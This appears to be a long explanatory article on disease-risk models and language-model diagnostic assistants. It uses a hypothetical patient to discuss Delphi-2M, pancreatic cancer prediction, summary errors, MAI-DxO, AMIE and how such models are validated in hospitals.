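Suppose the model gives Ruth a rate of 0.00017 a day for pancreatic cancer. Over a year, rate × time is 0.00017 × 365.25, or 0.062, and P is 1 − exp(−0.062), or about 6%. Over five years, P is 27%, slightly less than five times the one-year figure because a person can get a first diagnosis only once. But the five-year figure would be unreliable for Ruth. If a tumour caused her diabetes, a diagnosis is likely fairly soon, and if she is still well in two years, her rate should drop. The researchers accept a constant rate only for short periods, which is another reason for the "no event" tokens.

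A computer can also use the rates to simulate one possible future for a person. One disease's rate divided by the sum of all the rates is the chance that it will be the next entry in the record. The computer uses the rates to draw the next entry and its date at random, adds them to the record, recalculates the rates and repeats the process.

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project and tested it on another 100,639. Its average AUC across diseases was 0.76 when comparing people of the same sex and similar age. This fell to 0.70 when the model could use only entries from at least ten years before the diagnosis. The team then applied the model, unchanged, to 1.93 million people in Denmark, where its average AUC was 0.67. It had scored 0.69 on the same kind of test in the UK, so its performance was only very slightly worse in Denmark.

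Even with an average AUC of 0.76, Delphi-2M cannot predict most of an individual's future health. The researchers simulated the health of more than 63,000 participants from age 60 and compared the results with what actually happened. About 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct in the first year, and under 14% after 20 years. Predictions from age and sex alone were correct 12–13% of the time. Delphi-2M is therefore better suited to estimating how much illness a population will have than to telling one person what to expect.

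For heart disease and dementia, Delphi-2M did about as well as risk scores that doctors already use. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The blood test is therefore the better choice for a clinic that wants to find people with diabetes.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how the UK Biobank collected its data. Some participants had linked hospital records and others didn't. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model's predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times as high for people with any other hospital entry as for people with none. Some of that difference is reasonable, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but some of it arises only because the researchers could see those people's hospital records. The volunteers were also wealthier and more often White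 than the general population.

Recruitment caused a subtler problem. Everyone in the UK Biobank was alive when they joined, usually between 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before that point. Staff recorded smoking, drinking and weight on the day a person joined, so deaths began to appear in the data just after those entries. A model could easily have learned to associate the entries themselves with a higher risk of death. To prevent this, the researchers randomly moved the dates of these entries up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effect of smoking in the model.

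### The search for pancreatic cancer

An earlier sequence model looked only for pancreatic cancer, the disease Ruth's GP would worry about. In *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark, of whom 23,985 developed the cancer. Their best model, a transformer, predicted whether a person would be diagnosed within three years with an AUC of 0.879.

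The team also tested whether the order of diagnoses mattered. A simple model that used only a list of each patient's codes, without dates or order, scored 0.807, while a more flexible network that also ignored order scored 0.845. About half of the transformer's improvement over the simple model therefore came from flexibility rather than timing. Timing made more difference among the patients at highest risk. In the 1,000 people whom the transformer ranked highest out of a million, cancer was about 105 times as common as in a random group. For the flexible network without timing, the figure was about 27.

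Much of this performance depended on codes from the last few months before diagnosis, when doctors were already investigating. The Danish cancer patients had 95,358 codes in their final three months and 27,131 in the three months before that. When the researchers removed the final three months from the training data, the AUC fell to 0.843, and cancer was 48 times as common as in a random group, down from 105 times. The lower figure is still impressive, and it is a better guide to what the tool could add.

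The Danish model did much worse on US veterans, with an AUC of 0.71, although retraining on their records raised it to 0.78. Delphi-2M's performance dropped far less between the UK and Denmark, perhaps because its researchers reduced both datasets to the first occurrence of each disease. In Placido and colleagues' datasets, the typical veteran had 188 codes over 12 years, while the typical Dane had 22 over 23 years. A hospital that buys a model of this kind may therefore need to retrain it.

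*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several of the same researchers, added prescriptions to the input. The team suspected that billing distorts US diagnosis codes, since hospitals can add codes to justify expensive procedures, and thought a prescription would be a more reliable sign of what a doctor believed. They used the records of 15.9 million veterans, 19,426 of whom had pancreatic cancer, and again removed the last three months. The AUC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.789 with diagnoses alone, 0.763 with prescriptions alone and 0.822 with both.

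Zheng and colleagues also checked how long before diagnosis the model flagged patients. Among the highest-risk patients who did develop cancer, 37% were diagnosed more than 100 days after the prediction, and the rest within 100 days. A flag at Martin's month 14 review, about five months before his diagnosis, would have been among the earlier ones.

### When there are few confirmed cases

Both pancreatic cancer models were trained on about 20,000 cases. For a rare disease, a hospital may have a few dozen, and some of those will be recorded only in the notes, without a code. Specialists could produce good labels by reviewing thousands of records, but that would be slow and expensive.

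In weak supervision, software uses rough rules to produce many imperfect labels to train a model. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients with Huntington's disease, a rare inherited brain disorder that doctors may shorten to "HD". Those letters can stand for haemodialysis, a much more common kidney treatment. A rule can label most mentions correctly but not all. A model trained on those labels can learn from the surrounding words, such as "three times a week", and may be more accurate than the rule.

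*Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes* applied this approach to hospital discharge summaries. An existing tool searched the summaries for possible mentions of diseases. The researchers automatically labelled 127,150 of its matches and used them to train a model that filters out the false ones. They checked only 1,073 matches by hand, to test the result. The model removed many false matches and lost almost no true ones. It also worked on radiology reports from the US and Scotland, where retraining on the new reports raised the share of correct matches by 30 to 50 percentage points.

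*A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* describes a model meant to find diseases that no clinician has recorded. Training hides one diagnosis in a patient's record, along with any closely related codes that would reveal it, and the model predicts from the remaining diagnoses, age and sex whether the hidden diagnosis was in the record. Any diagnosis can be hidden, so a single record provides many training examples, and what the model learns from common diseases may help with rare ones.

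Besides case and control, the labels include a third category, "unknown", for patients who lack the diagnosis but have a related one. This avoids teaching the model that someone with a vague or partial diagnosis is definitely healthy. Patients who have the disease but no related code are still labeled as controls. The model's output alone can't show how many people are undiagnosed, because a high score for someone without the code might mean a missed disease or a mistake by the model, and the only way to tell is to examine the patient.

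InfEHR, a system from Mount Sinai in New York, needs only a small number of labels that doctors have confirmed. It turns each patient's record into a network of visits, tests, drugs and vital signs, linked by how they follow each other in time. It learns which combinations tend to occur together across many such networks, then uses the confirmed cases to calibrate its probabilities. According to Mount Sinai's *AI System Finds Crucial Clues for Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records*, it can also report that a record contains too little information for an answer. For a patient like Ruth, that could be more useful than a low score, which a busy GP might take as reassurance.

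*InfEHR* (2025) compared the system with rules that physicians had supplied, testing it on two conditions at hospitals in New York and California. One was kidney injury after surgery. The other was sepsis in newborns whose blood cultures grow no bacteria, so the usual test can't confirm the disease.

| | Sepsis in newborns (3% affected) | Kidney injury after surgery (21% affected) |
|---|---|---|
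| Sensitivity, InfEHR | 60% | 71% |
| Sensitivity, physicians' rules | 4% | 20% |
| Specificity, InfEHR | 98% | 93% |
| Specificity, physicians' rules | 99% | 98% |

Among 1,000 newborns, 30 would have this form of sepsis. InfEHR would flag 18 of them along with about 19 healthy babies, so about half of its flags would be correct. The rules would find one affected baby and wrongly flag about ten. Among 1,000 patients assessed for kidney injury, 210 would have it. InfEHR would find 149 of them and the rules only 42, with about 73% of flags correct for either method.

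These are large improvements over the rules, but a rule that misses 96% of affected babies is a weak baseline. Doctors on a ward can also examine the baby and talk to the nurse who has been watching it. The study doesn't show how many of the 18 babies they would have recognised without help.

### One model for many questions

Delphi-2M predicts a fixed list of diseases, and the pancreatic cancer models predict only one. A hospital might want to predict many other outcomes, such as whether a patient will return within 30 days or whether their potassium will rise after a new prescription. Training a separate model for each outcome takes time and data. Since about 2024, researchers have built general models of medical records that can predict outcomes without being trained specifically for each one.

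Most of these work by simulation, as described above for Delphi-2M. They generate perhaps 20 possible futures for a patient and count how many contain the event. This is a poor way to estimate small risks. Suppose such a model has learned that Ruth's risk of pancreatic cancer is 6%. On average, 1.2 of her 20 futures would include the cancer, but there is a 29% chance that none would, giving her a score of zero. Her GP would receive a flag only if at least two did, putting her score above the practice's threshold of 5%. That would depend mostly on luck, and would happen in only about a third of runs.

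*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes a patient's history and a question as input and outputs a probability directly. A question consists of an event and a period, such as a code for pancreatic cancer within the next 12 months. Users can add conditions, such as the patient first leaving hospital alive, and can start or end the period with an event instead of a date. The researchers trained the model on patients' histories paired with millions of randomly generated periods and conditions, and it learned to estimate the chance of every code in each period.

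They compared EveryQuery with a simulation model on three sets of US hospital records.

| Records | Patients | Average AUC of EveryQuery | Share of questions on which it beat simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, MIMIC-IV | 240,000 | 0.849 | 100% |
| Intensive care, NWICU | 24,000 | 0.866 | 67% |
| A large academic medical centre | 1.9 million | 0.836 | 94% |

On the smallest dataset, EveryQuery's average advantage over simulation was too small to distinguish from chance. On the other two it was large, especially for rare events, and each answer took about 580 times less computing. At the academic centre, EveryQuery did worse on only six of 100 questions, and three of those were among the five that covered outpatients in general. It predicted death better than simulation did, but was worse at predicting emergency visits and further appointments.

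The chance of an event within two years can't be lower than the chance within one, but EveryQuery's design doesn't enforce this. The researchers checked its predictions over increasingly long periods for many pairs of patients and codes. In the smallest dataset, 12.5% of these series contained at least one clear drop in the predicted chance, compared with 1.5% in MIMIC-IV. A clinician who tried several periods for the same patient would therefore sometimes get predictions that can't all be right.

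EveryQuery also works only with the codes of the dataset it was trained on, so each hospital system needs its own version. The researchers trained it only on points in a record with at least 50 earlier dates or times, which would exclude Ruth if she had only her four visits. Other models trained only on full records can do worse for people who rarely see a doctor, and EveryQuery may too.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of data in *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*. Their model, Apollo, uses 25 billion entries, including images and text as well as codes, from 7.2 million patients of one US hospital system over more than three decades. It compresses each patient's history into a list of numbers, which other software can use to make predictions or find patients with similar histories.

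The researchers tested Apollo on 322 tasks using 1.4 million patients who were not in the training data. Of these tasks, 95 involved predicting a new disease up to five years ahead, and 59 concerned the response to a treatment. The test was unusually broad, but all the patients came from the same hospital system as the training data. The Danish cancer model's fall from 0.88 to 0.71 shows that results from one system may not hold in another.

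General models also change who makes the clinical choice of what to predict. In the pancreatic cancer studies, researchers chose the outcome and could spend months checking its definition. With EveryQuery, anyone with access can choose an outcome by writing a question, and the academic centre's version has more than 21,000 codes to choose from. The user may not know that a code is rarely recorded or that it stands for a billing category. Chandak and colleagues tested 1,000 random questions on each dataset but dropped those with fewer than 40 cases, so the rarest outcomes remain largely unchecked.

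### Why a pattern need not be a cause

All of these models learn which entries tend to come before a diagnosis, but the two may be linked for several reasons. For example, new diabetes may appear in a patient's record before pancreatic cancer because the cancer caused it. Long-standing diabetes may also make the cancer more likely, or being overweight may contribute to both. People with diabetes may also see doctors more often, so doctors are more likely to find a cancer they have. A model could give diabetes the same weight in all four situations.

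The distinction affects what a clinician should do, but a risk score of 6% isn't enough to choose a course. If a tumour caused Ruth's diabetes, better control of her blood sugar won't prevent the cancer, but a scan might find it. If diabetes leads to cancer, treating it well could lower her risk.

Metformin, which Ruth's GP prescribed, shows how misleading it can be to treat a predictor as a cause. Zheng and colleagues found it among the ten prescriptions that contributed most to high-risk patients' scores, yet they also cite research that links it to a lower risk of pancreatic cancer. The prescription probably serves as a sign that a patient has diabetes. If Ruth stopped taking metformin, her blood sugar would rise and a later score might fall, without any reduction in her chance of having cancer.

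Taneja and colleagues found mammography and flu vaccination among the useful predictors of dementia. Neither is a plausible cause. Mammograms are mostly for women in a certain age range, and the researchers note that people who attend screening tend to be wealthier, better educated and insured. They also cite a study in which high blood pressure stopped predicting Alzheimer's once patients were matched on other characteristics. Doctors know that blood pressure affects the brain, so even a medically sensible predictor may be useful to a model because it is associated with other patient characteristics.

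Researchers often publish lists of the inputs that most affect a model's predictions. They usually make these lists by hiding or shuffling one input at a time and measuring how much the predictions change. For one UK Biobank participant, such an analysis showed that a series of digestive diagnoses had raised Delphi-2M's estimate for pancreatic cancer 19-fold shortly before doctors found the disease. Those diagnoses could have been early effects of the tumour, or doctors' first attempts to explain its symptoms. Shmatko and colleagues also noticed that two diseases often influenced the model's predictions of each other about equally. Causal effects are not usually this symmetrical, and the team warns against treating the model's links as causal.

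Groups of symptoms require similar caution. Delphi-2M represents each disease as a point in a mathematical space, where diseases that occur in the same people tend to lie close together. Both main types of diabetes ended up near the eye and nerve damage that diabetes causes, although nobody had given the model any medical knowledge. That grouping reflects a real medical relationship, but some other diagnoses were close together because they came from the same source, such as hospital records. A researcher could mistake one of those groups for a new syndrome when it only reflects which participants had linked hospital data.

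In the keyword study, Li and colleagues trained separate models by ethnicity. "Pain" was among the ten strongest predictors of Alzheimer's for White veterans, while "getting lost" was prominent for Black veterans. The disease may present differently in the two groups, doctors may write different things about them, or Black veterans may reach a doctor at a later stage. Counting words in notes isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

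The published results show that InfEHR identifies affected patients more often than the physicians' rules do, which a system can achieve by matching patterns very well. They don't support the claim of Justin Kauffman, the study's lead author, who said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the system's approach is "the difference between simply matching patterns and uncovering causation". Knowing the order of events doesn't establish causation either, because a doctor's suspicion comes before a diagnosis without causing the illness. To show that something causes an outcome, researchers would normally need a trial that changes it for some patients and not others, or a careful comparison that rules out other explanations.

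A warning tool can use signs that don't cause the disease. Ruth's weight loss would be a good reason to order a scan even though losing weight doesn't cause cancer. But a link that isn't causal can depend on habits that may change. If doctors began to prescribe metformin widely for weight loss, the drug would no longer be a reliable sign of diabetes, and a model trained on older records would overestimate the cancer risk of many people who took it.

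## Language models that read a history and suggest diagnoses

Delphi-2M had no input for Ruth's backache or weight loss. A language model can use both because it accepts text and numbers as they appear in the record, and it writes its answer in sentences that a GP can read. Getting from the record to the answer usually takes five steps: choosing which documents to read, extracting findings and dates, summarising them, listing possible diagnoses, and proposing a question or test.

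### From the record to a suggestion

Suppose Ruth's GP opens an assistant of this kind at the month 14 review and asks how her diabetes is going.

Ruth's record is short enough for a model to read in full. A patient with 20 years of hospital care may have thousands of pages, which would be slow and expensive to process for every question, and models are more likely to overlook a detail in a long text. Many tools search the record first. The software cuts it into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the GP's question in the same way and gives the model only the passages with the most similar numbers. A blood pressure check in month 1 has little to do with diabetes, so the search may skip it, along with the weight the nurse recorded that day.

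In newer tools called agents, the model chooses what to look up. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide an agent's work into planning, action, reflection and memory. For Ruth, an agent might plan to check her blood sugar, drugs and weight, search the record for each, identify that nobody weighed her between months 1 and 14, and store all this for her next visit. Dinc and Ardic want a clinician to explicitly approve any action with a large effect on the patient before the agent takes it. Searches would rarely need approval, even though the choice of searches determines what the GP sees.

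In the extraction step, the model lists each finding with its date and whether the patient had it. Language models handle phrases like "no improvement in back pain" much better than a plain word search, because they use the surrounding words. Dates are harder, because the model has to turn "sore back for some weeks", in a note from month 6, into "back pain since about month 5".

The model then writes a summary. Some tools, like the assistant in Abu Dhabi, stop there, and others go on to a differential diagnosis. A risk model relies on the recorded outcomes of past patients, but a general language model produces text likely to follow from the summary, given the medical writing in its training data. Finally, the language model may propose a question or a test to narrow the list of diagnoses. For Ruth, the easiest useful step would be to ask about her appetite.

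### How a summary can settle the case

Here is Ruth's record as the assistant might receive it.

| Month | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Blood pressure check. Weight 74 kg. |
| 6 | Sore back for some weeks, has been gardening. Painkiller. |
| 10 | Tired and thirsty. Blood sugar high. Type 2 diabetes. Metformin. Advised to lose weight. |
| 14 | Diabetes review. Weight 66 kg, patient pleased. |

The assistant might write this summary: "Woman of 64 with type 2 diabetes, on metformin since month 10. Has lost weight since receiving advice and now weighs 66 kg." It reads well, and the sensible suggestion from it is to continue the treatment.

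It might also write this one: "Woman of 64 with diabetes first recorded in month 10. Weight fell from 74 kg in month 1 to 66 kg in month 14, with no weights in between. Back pain in month 6." This version gives a model or a doctor a reason to suggest pancreatic cancer. If Ruth has a tumour, the first summary would lead to the wrong diagnosis even if the later steps worked perfectly.

The first summary omits the back pain and the weight in month 1. It also invents a time for Ruth's weight loss. "Since receiving advice" puts the start in month 10 or later, but nobody knows when she lost the weight. A summary can also get a date wrong by repeating "sore back for some weeks" in month 14 as though the pain were recent.

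A GP can catch a made-up detail in the summary by looking for the matching entry in the record, but omissions are harder to catch because the GP has to read the record itself, which the summary was meant to avoid. The GP's question also affects what the summary includes. Asking "What has changed since last year?" would probably have brought up both weights, while "How is her diabetes?" might not.

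Studies of these errors count different things, so their results need careful reading. Khaleej Times mentions a 2025 study of heart failure records in which doctors worked just as accurately with AI summaries but did not finish their tasks significantly faster. The accuracy result is reassuring, but a doctor can get the right answer from a summary with gaps if the missing facts don't bear on the task. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 conversations between patients and AMIE, an experimental Google system that asks about symptoms and writes a summary for the doctor. Clinicians who watched the conversations found one hallucination, meaning information with no basis, and stepped in five times to clarify something.

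One hallucination in 98 conversations is a low rate, but that rate doesn't carry over to summaries of medical records. AMIE had one short conversation to summarise, with the patient there to correct it, whereas a long record contains copied notes and contradictory dates. A hospital could measure omissions by asking clinicians to list the important facts in a sample of records before they see the summaries, then counting how many each summary leaves out.

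### Words instead of a calibrated number

Ruth's practice can check the calibration of the risk model that gave her 6%. A language model might instead write that pancreatic cancer is "less likely but important to exclude", which one GP could take to mean 1% and another 20%.

The GP can ask the model how likely a disease is. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested this with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used five primary care cases for which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. Overall, o1-preview's estimates were slightly closer to reference values set by experts than those of the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

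Five cases are far too few to show whether a model's risk estimates are calibrated. Even if an estimate of 6% were exactly right, the number of cancers among 100 patients given that estimate could easily range from 2 to 11 by chance. A practice would need many hundreds of patients with known outcomes before it could treat the model's estimates like a tested risk score.

A language model may also give different answers to the same record. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random, and an early choice affects everything after it. Suppose pancreatic cancer appears in the differential diagnosis in 70% of runs on Ruth's record. If two GPs each ran the model once, there would be a 42% chance that only one of them saw it listed (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Developers can make the model always pick the most likely token, but a small change in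 how the nurse words a note may still change the list. It is better to run the model several times and report how often each diagnosis appears, though this takes more computation and the resulting percentage is not the patient's risk.

Doctors also disagree about the same record, so a fair test compares the variation in a model's answers with the variation among doctors. But a GP expects a personal opinion from a colleague, and may expect software to give the same answer every time.

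Brodeur and colleagues had doctors score written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, using a ten-point scale for how well a clinician documents their thinking. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, experienced physicians on 28 of 80 and doctors in training on 16 of 72. The scale measures the quality of the explanation, but the model may not have used those reasons to reach its answer. In the same cases, the model was not significantly better than the doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

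For Ruth, a language model would probably cite back pain as a reason to suspect pancreatic cancer, because textbooks do, although back pain was evidence against it in the Australian records. Her new diabetes may have influenced the model's suggestion more, but the GP can't tell that from the text. The GP can still check whether each stated fact is in the record and whether it supports the conclusion.

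### Difficult published cases

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic software on case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which an expert works through a real and usually puzzling case. Brodeur and colleagues gave 143 of them to the language model o1-preview. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. It chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where it was asked for one, and doctors rated only 1.5% of its choices as unhelpful. Some of the reports could have been in the model's training data, but it did not do significantly worse on cases published after that data ended.

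These tests give the model findings that a doctor has already collected and selected. A study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 gave Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) a more realistic task. The system started with a brief description of the patient and had to get all other information by asking questions or ordering tests that each had an estimated price. It could stop and commit to a diagnosis at any point. The medical term for this is sequential diagnosis, and it tests a system's ability to gather the right information as well as to reach the right diagnosis.

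MAI-DxO is a set of instructions around a language model. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* describes the 2025 version, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another picks the most informative test, a third argues against the leading explanation, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks the quality of the work. In one case, a language model without MAI-DxO suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of tests and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about exposure to poisons and found, at a cost of $795, that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser.

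IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives the main results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 published NEJM cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency visits from hospital records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians' scores were low partly because of the test conditions. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they were generalists who could consult reference works. They had no specialists or colleagues to ask. In a hospital, a case hard enough for the NEJM would normally go to a specialist or a team. The result is good evidence that the system outperforms a generalist working alone on such a case, but it doesn't show how the system compares with those specialists or teams. On the emergency visits, which are closer to a generalist's usual work, the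 gap was smaller, at about 34 percentage points instead of 47.

About 43 points of MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over the physicians also came from the underlying language model, GPT-5. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos* (2026) reports that GPT-5 without the panel solved 78.9% of the published cases at an estimated $8,400 each. MAI-DxO added about four points and saved about $3,000 a case. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to accuracy or cost.

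Inc. Russia's figures for other models are less consistent. GPT-5.5, though newer than GPT-5, solved only 72% of the difficult cases on its own and almost 87% with MAI-DxO. On emergency visits it scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, rose from 46.4% to almost 69% with MAI-DxO. A hospital can't assume that a newer model will do better in an existing tool, so it should test the tool again whenever the vendor changes the model.

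Published cases also leave out ordinary patients. Each has a diagnosis interesting enough to publish, so a system that always favours an unusual explanation would lose little accuracy on these cases. In general practice, favouring unusual explanations would lead to unnecessary scans for many people like Ruth.

### Tests on real hospital records

Notes from a working emergency department are messier than a case report, and most of the patients have more common diseases. Brodeur and colleagues drew 76 patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They gave the text in each record to two experienced internal medicine physicians and to o1, the full version of o1-preview. The model and the physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and on admission to a ward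 or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the unlabeled lists and could almost never tell who had written them.

The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

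The model led Physician 1 by nine patients at the first assessment but by only two at admission, when the doctors had more information. An early lead is valuable because staff know least at that point and a delay can do the most harm. The two scoring physicians gave the same score only 54% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

All the participants worked from text, so the physicians couldn't see how ill the patient looked or ask questions, as they could have at the bedside. The text also contained other clinicians' judgement, since even at the first assessment a nurse had chosen what to ask and write down. Brodeur and colleagues describe the task as a proof of concept because emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home before anyone settles on a diagnosis. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language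 model on the reasoning tasks*, and the published title omits "Superhuman".

OpenAI has released several stronger models since o1, so current models can probably do better than these figures with the same records. MAI-DxO's results on 325 emergency visits are some evidence of this, because the visits came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research collection of real emergency records. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because MAI-DxO had to request its information, and a simulation built on past visits has no real result to return for a test that the patient's doctors never did.

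Another system, Mira, built by academic researchers in Germany, takes on more of the work of a hospital ward. Constantin (2026), in *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis*, reports that it operated a simulated medical record with more than 85,000 possible actions, including tests, prescriptions and hospital admissions. It correctly diagnosed about 87% of more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors. It did best on conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. Ruth's illness, if she has one, is unlike those conditions, because none of the results in her record would settle the diagnosis.

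Of the systems in this section, AMIE is the one that was tested on patients who didn't yet have a diagnosis. Libnanews' *AMIE* describes the study, run in a Boston primary care clinic from April to November 2025. Patients with a new problem chatted with AMIE in writing up to five days before their appointment, while a doctor followed every conversation live. The clinicians' final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%. The 90% figure is the least useful, since a GP with ten minutes can't investigate seven possibilities.

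AMIE worked without a full medical record or a physical examination, so those figures reflect what it could do by asking questions alone. A system like this could have learned about Ruth's appetite. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses can also cause distress. One clinician judged a conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, as a possibility. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people who didn't speak English, had a known pregnancy or came with a psychiatric problem.

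Much of this evidence comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, and its clinics, including the 76 emergency patients, the records in MIMIC-IV-ED and the AMIE study. Microsoft plans its next test of MAI-DxO there too. Consenting patients will receive their usual care while the system makes separate recommendations for comparison. Language models may lose less accuracy at a new hospital than the pancreatic cancer model, which lost a lot between Denmark and the United States, because they don't learn one hospital's coding habits. Their accuracy still depends on how fully a hospital's staff write notes, so other hospitals will need their own tests.

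### What clinicians ask

Nearly all of these studies test whether a model can name the disease, but clinicians who use language models mostly want to know other things. The best data on this come from OpenEvidence, a US website. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) describes it as a search aid for clinicians. A doctor types a question, with details of the patient if they wish, and receives an answer with references. The doctor therefore summarises the history by choosing which parts to type in.

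The medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of the site's use, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, on 15 October 2026. It covers about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that time, the site's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management and 13.9% diagnosis. For nurse practitioners, the shares were 34.3% and 17.3%.

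Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that the percentages come from a sample of 38.8 million questions, which a language model sorted into categories. The percentages therefore include any errors the model made. The treatment questions were about choosing a drug, adjusting a dose, checking safety and handling complications. If the sample is representative, the 13.9% of questions about diagnosis comes to about 24 million of the physicians' 172.1 million questions.

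Doctors also often asked about matters outside their own specialty. The share was 35% for cancer and blood specialists, about 70% for surgeons, and 88% for emergency doctors, who see every kind of illness. Doctors are least likely to spot a wrong answer when the problem is unfamiliar, though it is sensible to ask for help with one. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more.

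The study measured use and did not check whether the answers were correct. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the study, adds that JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company.

There are fewer tests of treatment advice than of diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues included five written cases about what to do next, marked against a scheme that 25 experts had agreed on. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians with their usual resources, but five cases can't cover the range of drugs, doses and complications that doctors ask about. When AMIE was tested with real patients, evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money than AMIE's.

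References help a doctor check an answer, but the JAMA editorial accompanying the study warns that a source may be misread or may not apply to the patient. Suppose Ruth's GP asked the site which drug to try next for type 2 diabetes. The site could quote the right guideline accurately, but the advice would still be wrong for Ruth if a tumour had caused her diabetes.

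## Testing the model and choosing when it raises a flag

Before Ruth's GP can rely on a score of 6%, someone has to check that the model works at her practice and in the year of her visit. Developers and hospitals do this in stages, starting with old records and ending with current patients. Someone also has to decide how high a score must be to raise a flag.

### From held-out patients to a silent run

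The easiest test uses patients whose records the developers kept out of training. *Development and validation of an electronic health record 3‐year risk model* (Hanson, Crain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the chance of a dementia diagnosis within three years. It was trained on 70,699 patients aged 65 or over and tested on 30,299 others, and the AUC was 0.80 in both groups. If the model had memorised quirks of its training patients, the AUC would have been lower in the second group, perhaps 0.70 compared with 0.95 in the first. Passing this test doesn't prove much else, because all the patients came from the same set of records and had their index visit in 2017, so a data leak or an odd coding habit would have raised both figures.

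Developers can also train a model on earlier years and test it on later ones. A model fails this test if its AUC falls or its predicted risks stop matching actual outcomes as the test year gets further from the training years. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding, laboratory equipment, patients and clinical practice as causes, and notes that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably during it. Testing Ruth's model on recent years could reveal a change such as wider use of metformin for weight loss.

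A test at another hospital is harder to pass because the patients, equipment and coding habits all change at once. The Danish pancreatic cancer model did much worse on US veterans. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports on a Dutch model meant to help GPs recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The researchers tested it on patients from two hospitals, and the AUC was at least 0.80 at one and 0.70 at the other. If they had used data from only one hospital, their conclusion would have depended on which one.

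A model can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis prediction model made by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals in the Boston area. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 25 or more as a flag.

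| Age | Visits with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged about a third of the old patients without it. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. The youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true sensitivity for that group could be from about a quarter to a half. The AUC for all ages together was 0.86, but part of that came from ranking old patients above young ones. The model was much less accurate among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

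Tuttle and colleagues found similar results for men and women and across racial groups. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so this check could not reveal whether doctors tend to miss sepsis in a particular group.

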